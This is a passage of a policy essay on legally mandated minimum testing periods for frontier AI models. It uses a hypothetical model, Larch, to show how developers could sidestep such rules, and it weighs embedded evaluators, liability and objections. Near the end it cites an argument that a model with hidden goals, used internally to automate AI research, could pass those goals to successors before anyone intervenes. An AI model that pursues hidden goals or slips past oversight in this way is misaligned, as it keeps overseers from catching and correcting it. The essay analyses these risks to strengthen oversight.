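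A rule could set a minimum number of tester-hours and trials as well as days, much as drug regulators specify a number of patients. The EU Code already addresses the quality of testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use up-to-date elicitation methods that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, for example by adjusting rate limits and computing budgets.

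Testing hours are easier to fake than dates. A company could reach a high total by hiring 20 inexperienced contractors to type the same familiar attacks. An auditor would need to check who did the work and what they tried, which takes more effort than comparing two dates. Counting hours therefore gives up some of the simplicity that made a minimum period attractive.

The company could also release Larch as a minor update, "version 3.2" of an existing model, and argue that the old tests still apply. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets a company skip independent external evaluation if it can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The company also need not publish a summary of its report on the model. These allowances are reasonable in themselves, since repeating a month of tests for a trivial change would waste the time of scarce testers.

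A company could avoid a minimum testing period by releasing a series of small updates. Suppose a new wait applies only when a model is at least 10% more capable than the previous release, and the company ships an update every month that adds 4%. No update ever reaches the threshold. annawang would instead compare each model with the last one that completed its wait. The third update would then be 12% more capable and would have to wait. The company would also face a penalty if it claimed a model was exempt and later found that it wasn't.

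But a capability test would have missed the GPT-4o update, which was harmful because it flattered people. A rule would also need a shorter check for changes in behavior. That check could be quick if the tests already existed, but there were none for flattery.

**Changes after testing.** On the 12th day, testers discover that they can persuade Larch to help with a cyberattack. The company retrains it, finishes on the 20th day and launches. The retrained model is probably safer in that respect, but nobody outside the company has checked the fix or looked for side effects.

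One remedy is to restart the testing period after any change to the model. This would prevent the company from switching models, but it would also delay the launch whenever the company fixed a problem. If testers found three problems one after another, each late in a new testing period, the wait before launch would grow from 20 business days to as many as 80, or nearly four months. The company would have a strong incentive to argue that a flaw wasn't worth fixing, or to add a filter instead of changing the model's weights.

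A fairer rule would make the new wait depend on the size of the change, as the FDA does when it takes either two or six months to review a company's reply. For example, retraining that fixes a known safety problem might require five more days, with testers checking the repair and a sample of their earlier results. Training that adds new abilities would require the full 20 days.

**Internal use during testing.** While outsiders test Larch, the company's staff use it to help build the next model. This is legal because the law covers only public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of Anthropic, which began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and still had not released the model to the public four months later.

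annawang's rule would start the wait before internal use. The company could keep training a checkpoint while it waited, but could use it only for safety testing. annawang decided against also blocking work on the next checkpoint, because companies would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one named checkpoint to be used early. An example would be a corrected model that could stop an older one from causing damage.

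This broad ban is easier to enforce than Anthropic's narrower one. An auditor checking Anthropic's ban would have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and a single experiment can do both. Under annawang's rule, the auditor would only have to check that nobody used the model outside the safety tests. But the rule would also prevent staff from finding problems through real work, as they did when OpenAI's tests missed failures in its long-running model.

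**Results that can't stop the release.** On the 19th day, the testers report that they have broken Larch's safeguards against biological misuse. The company launches the next morning anyway. This complies with the law, which sets a minimum length for testing but places no conditions on the results.

One modest remedy is for developers to disclose how much time they spent on the results, as recommended in STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. If a developer reported one day, readers would know that nobody had seriously considered the findings. A law could go further and reserve the last five of the 20 days for that work, with no new tests except to check a surprising result.

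Disclosure still leaves the decision with the company. Amodei argues that the government should be able to block both the public release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this but expects disputes, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them.

Liability could discourage all six tactics. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Under that rule, if Larch later helped someone attack a hospital, the company could not defend itself just by pointing to its 20 days, and the testers' report from the 19th day would be damaging evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei but thinks liability is not enough on its own. Liability also works badly for the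 worst cases, where the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Most of these tactics rely on outsiders arriving late and seeing little. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company throughout a model's development. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes them as one of five elements of a federal law. They would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors.

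In Larch's case, an embedded evaluator would know that the testers' checkpoint was four weeks out of date, that staff were already using the model, and that executives had set the launch date before the tests began. Because access would be continuous, there would be no starting date to manipulate. Continuous access also fits METR's view that oversight should start before training, with forecasts of a model's abilities.

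Embedded evaluators can have continuous access and still do little testing. Two of them working full-time would put in about 320 hours in four weeks, and they would spend many of those hours in meetings or reading documents. They would still need specialists to test for biological misuse or write new hacking tasks. Embedded evaluators are therefore more useful for enforcing a minimum testing period than for replacing it. They could confirm that the specialists had the right version of the model, enough queries and truthful answers from the company.

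The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. They may become reluctant to cause trouble if they spend years beside a company's engineers, rely on its systems and perhaps hope to work there. The EU Code defines an independent external person as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator on the company's payroll would not meet that definition, and one who needed its permission to use a computer or publish a finding might not either. Rotating evaluators between companies and paying them from a common fund would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how a company works.

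### Objections

Critics can fairly ask where 20 days comes from. Drug regulators chose six months partly because they had records of when side effects tend to appear, and nobody has comparable records for AI. The EU Code could eventually supply some. Companies that sign it must keep descriptions of their evaluations and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within ten if it is involved in a death. A final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, must analyze the causes. After enough incidents, regulators could compare them with the testing each model received, if they also knew how many hours testers had worked and how much people had used the model.

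A minimum testing period can also become the normal one. Many drug companies test far more people than the guideline asks for, because they need large trials to prove that a drug works. AI developers can show in an afternoon that a model works, so they have no similar reason to exceed the minimum. A company that would otherwise have given testers two months might decide that 20 business days is the responsible standard. But nearly all documented testing periods are shorter than that, so a binding 20-business-day rule would currently lengthen more tests than it shortened.

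A minimum testing period would be hardest on smaller companies, which may have only one important product and little money to pay staff while they wait to release it. Whether this matters depends on which companies have to comply. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. Under the AI Act, coverage depends partly on whether a model's training used more than a fixed amount of computing power, and the drafters warned that this threshold might soon stop working well. If computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will take in companies that are far from the frontier. A threshold based on a model's abilities or the company's revenue would spare more of them. California's SB 53 sets no minimum testing period, but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual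 revenue to report on a model's risks before release.

There may also be too few qualified testers. If ten companies each released six models a year, and one team tested each model for 20 days, the testing would take 1,200 team-days. At about 230 working days a year, that is full-time work for more than five teams, and each model needs several specialist teams. The EU Code lets a company skip external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. This exemption keeps a shortage of testers from stopping releases altogether, but it might also mean that the companies that make the least effort to find a tester have the least testing.

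*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a more basic objection to any rule that delays only public release. It argues that the dangerous step comes earlier, when a company lets a model automate AI research. A model with hidden goals of its own could pass them on to its successors, and it might be too late to intervene by the time one of those was up for release. The delay would also widen the gap between the models a company has and the ones everyone else knows about. Governments and outside researchers would have less time to react, and a small group would have sole use of the most powerful systems.

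A fixed delay would also matter more as progress speeds up. If AI models' abilities double every four months, a company that holds back each model for four weeks has private models that are about 17% more capable, relative to the public ones, than they would be without the delay. If abilities double every month, the difference is about 90%.

The post's author calls these views tentative and accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. That concession is important because much of outside evaluators' pre-release work is testing for biological and cyber misuse. For models that could nearly automate AI research, the author would have companies reverse the usual order and release a model to the public before using it to build the next one. This would narrow the gap but expose the public to any flaw testers missed.

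Holding a model back from both public release and use in AI research would avoid widening the gap, and elifland and romeo consider a uniform rule that does this. Under such a rule, Larch's developer could neither release Larch nor use it for AI research during the 20 business days of testing. The developer would lose research time as well as sales, so it would have a stronger reason to dispute whether Larch was new enough to need testing.
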